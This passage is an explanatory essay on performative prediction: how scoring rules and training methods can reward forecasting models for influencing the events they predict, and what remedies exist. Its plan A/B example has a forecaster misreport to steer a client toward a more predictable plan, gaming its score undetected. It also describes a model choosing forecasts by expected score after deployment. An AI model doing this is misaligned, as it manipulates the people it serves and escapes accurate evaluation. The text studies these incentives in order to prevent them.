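Some training methods lead to fixed points because they treat each outcome as given. In the running example, if a developer repeatedly retrains the model on the events that followed its last forecast, its reports go from 0% to 20%, 30%, 35% and 37.5%, and approach 40%. Gradient training on the score also leads to the fixed point if it holds the outcome constant. For the Brier reward, the average gradient with respect to the report is then 2(f(r) − r), which is zero at the fixed point. This gradient ignores the report's effect on the event, so it gives the model no incentive to influence the event.

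Policy gradients can account for that influence, because they reinforce whichever reports scored higher. If the developer publishes each attempt separately and waits for the outcome that follows, training in the running example moves toward 0%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a search over training settings could have the same effect. If a developer keeps the settings that produce the best total score, she may select for influence even though each model's updates don't account for it.

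With GRPO, the reward for making an event more predictable depends on whether the forecasts in a group share an outcome. Turtel and colleagues trained on events that had already happened, so no forecast could change them. A live system might publish one of eight similar forecasts and score all eight against the same event. If the published forecast makes the event more predictable, all eight scores rise almost equally, and subtracting the group's mean removes most of the gain. If each forecast goes to a different reader and has its own outcome, the gain goes only to the forecast that caused it.

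Training on past events may not be enough. Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model could learn to choose forecasts by their expected score and keep doing so after deployment, when it can account for its forecasts' effects.

A fixed point also has to exist. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public economic forecasts were generally impossible because they could defeat themselves. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts how Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered in 1954 with proofs that accurate forecasts can exist. The proofs used fixed-point theorems, which require the event's probability to change continuously with the forecast.

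People who act on thresholds can cause such jumps. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses an event that happens exactly when the forecast is 50% or less. No forecast is right, and a model retrained only on the latest outcome alternates between 0% and 100% forever. A model that reports the average of all past outcomes does better, because its forecasts settle around 50% and half the events happen. If it starts at 0%, its next five forecasts are 100%, 50%, 67%, 50% and 60%.

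Farina and Perdomo prove a general version for no-regret algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer picks at random from all the models such an algorithm has produced, no single alternative would have done noticeably better on the resulting data. This holds no matter how the forecasts affect events.

Perdomo shows that a developer can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently if the model may randomise, but that these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose an event's chance always equals the published forecast. A forecaster who always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier loss of 0.25, while one who reports 0% or 100% has a loss of zero. Whether the second forecaster is better depends on which outcome she brings about, and the Brier score does not measure that.

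### Forecasting each action separately

A client can avoid many of these problems by asking what would happen under each action she might take. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases exceeds 50%. If distancing always prevents the outbreak and doing nothing always allows it, no single forecast can be right. But the pair of forecasts "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right and stays right after publication.

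This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed actions. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if the score-keeper knows only which variables can affect which, this condition is also necessary to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. The list of actions therefore has to be detailed enough to capture every way the forecast could affect the outcome. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant but does not specify the dish. A forecast that he won't enjoy the meal could come true because it leads him to order something cheap.

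Conditional forecasts create another problem, because the client observes the result of only one action. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 25%, and the client chooses whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the client chooses A, and her expected Brier loss is 0.25. If she reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the client chooses B, and her expected loss falls to about 0.19. This halves the client's chance of success, but nobody can observe her error, because her forecast for B is accurate and the client never tries A.

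Boeken and colleagues distinguish observational propriety, which rewards accuracy about the action taken, from counterfactual propriety, which rewards accuracy about the actions not taken. In this example, the Brier reward has only observational propriety. Ordinary scoring rules lose even that if the client may respond to forecasts in any way. For instance, she might choose the more predictable plan only when the forecaster gives a particular wrong number for it.

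### What the score-keeper has to know

Rewarding the forecaster partly for the client's results can restore observational propriety and lead the client to the best action. Boeken and colleagues add a small accuracy score to the client's own utility, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. They give the accuracy score a weight smaller than the smallest difference in expected utility between any two actions, so accuracy can never outweigh a better expected result.

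If success is worth 1 in the example, that difference is 0.25. With a multiplier of 0.2 and an accuracy score of 1 minus the Brier loss, an honest forecaster scores 0.65 on average and one that steers the client to B scores 0.41. The score-keeper has to know the client's utility function and a lower limit on the difference. The forecaster still has no strict incentive to be accurate about the plan the client rejects.

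Another method removes the reward for predictability by estimating only the misreporting penalty. If two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, follow the same forecast and action, the score-keeper can charge

(r − y₁)(r − y₂).

The average charge is (r − f(r))², so in the running example the best report is 40%. Boeken and colleagues give a version for larger samples. The score-keeper does not need to know how the forecast affects events, but she needs at least two outcomes for each action taken. That is feasible for a treatment given to many patients but not for a single election. An accurate forecast has an expected charge of zero under either plan A or plan B, so the method gives the forecaster no reason to steer the client toward B or away from it.

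A client who chooses partly at random can also reward honesty about the actions she is less likely to take. Suppose she chooses the plan with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. As with missing outcomes, the score-keeper can divide each score by the probability of observing it, so the forecaster does best by being honest about both plans. The score-keeper has to know these probabilities, and none can be zero. Dividing by 10% multiplies the rarely chosen plan's scores by ten, which adds noise. Few clients would also agree to try a disastrous plan, even occasionally.

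Hudson's remedy does not require the client's utility function or repeated outcomes. Two forecasters report on every action, and each receives her own score minus the other's. A more predictable event raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the client towards one. If both report 20% for plan A, either can do better by reporting her true probability instead. A client who acts on the most favourable forecast then chooses A, and the honest forecaster outscores the other by 0.09 on average under the Brier reward.

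Hudson tested this in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training could use each forecast's effect on the client's choice. Ordinary training made the forecasts less accurate across all actions, and the client's results stopped improving early. When forecasters competed, accuracy and the client's results both kept improving. The proofs assume all forecasters have the same information. In the simulation, competition still worked when two randomly altered versions of one model gave different forecasts, but Hudson has not tested competition on real events.
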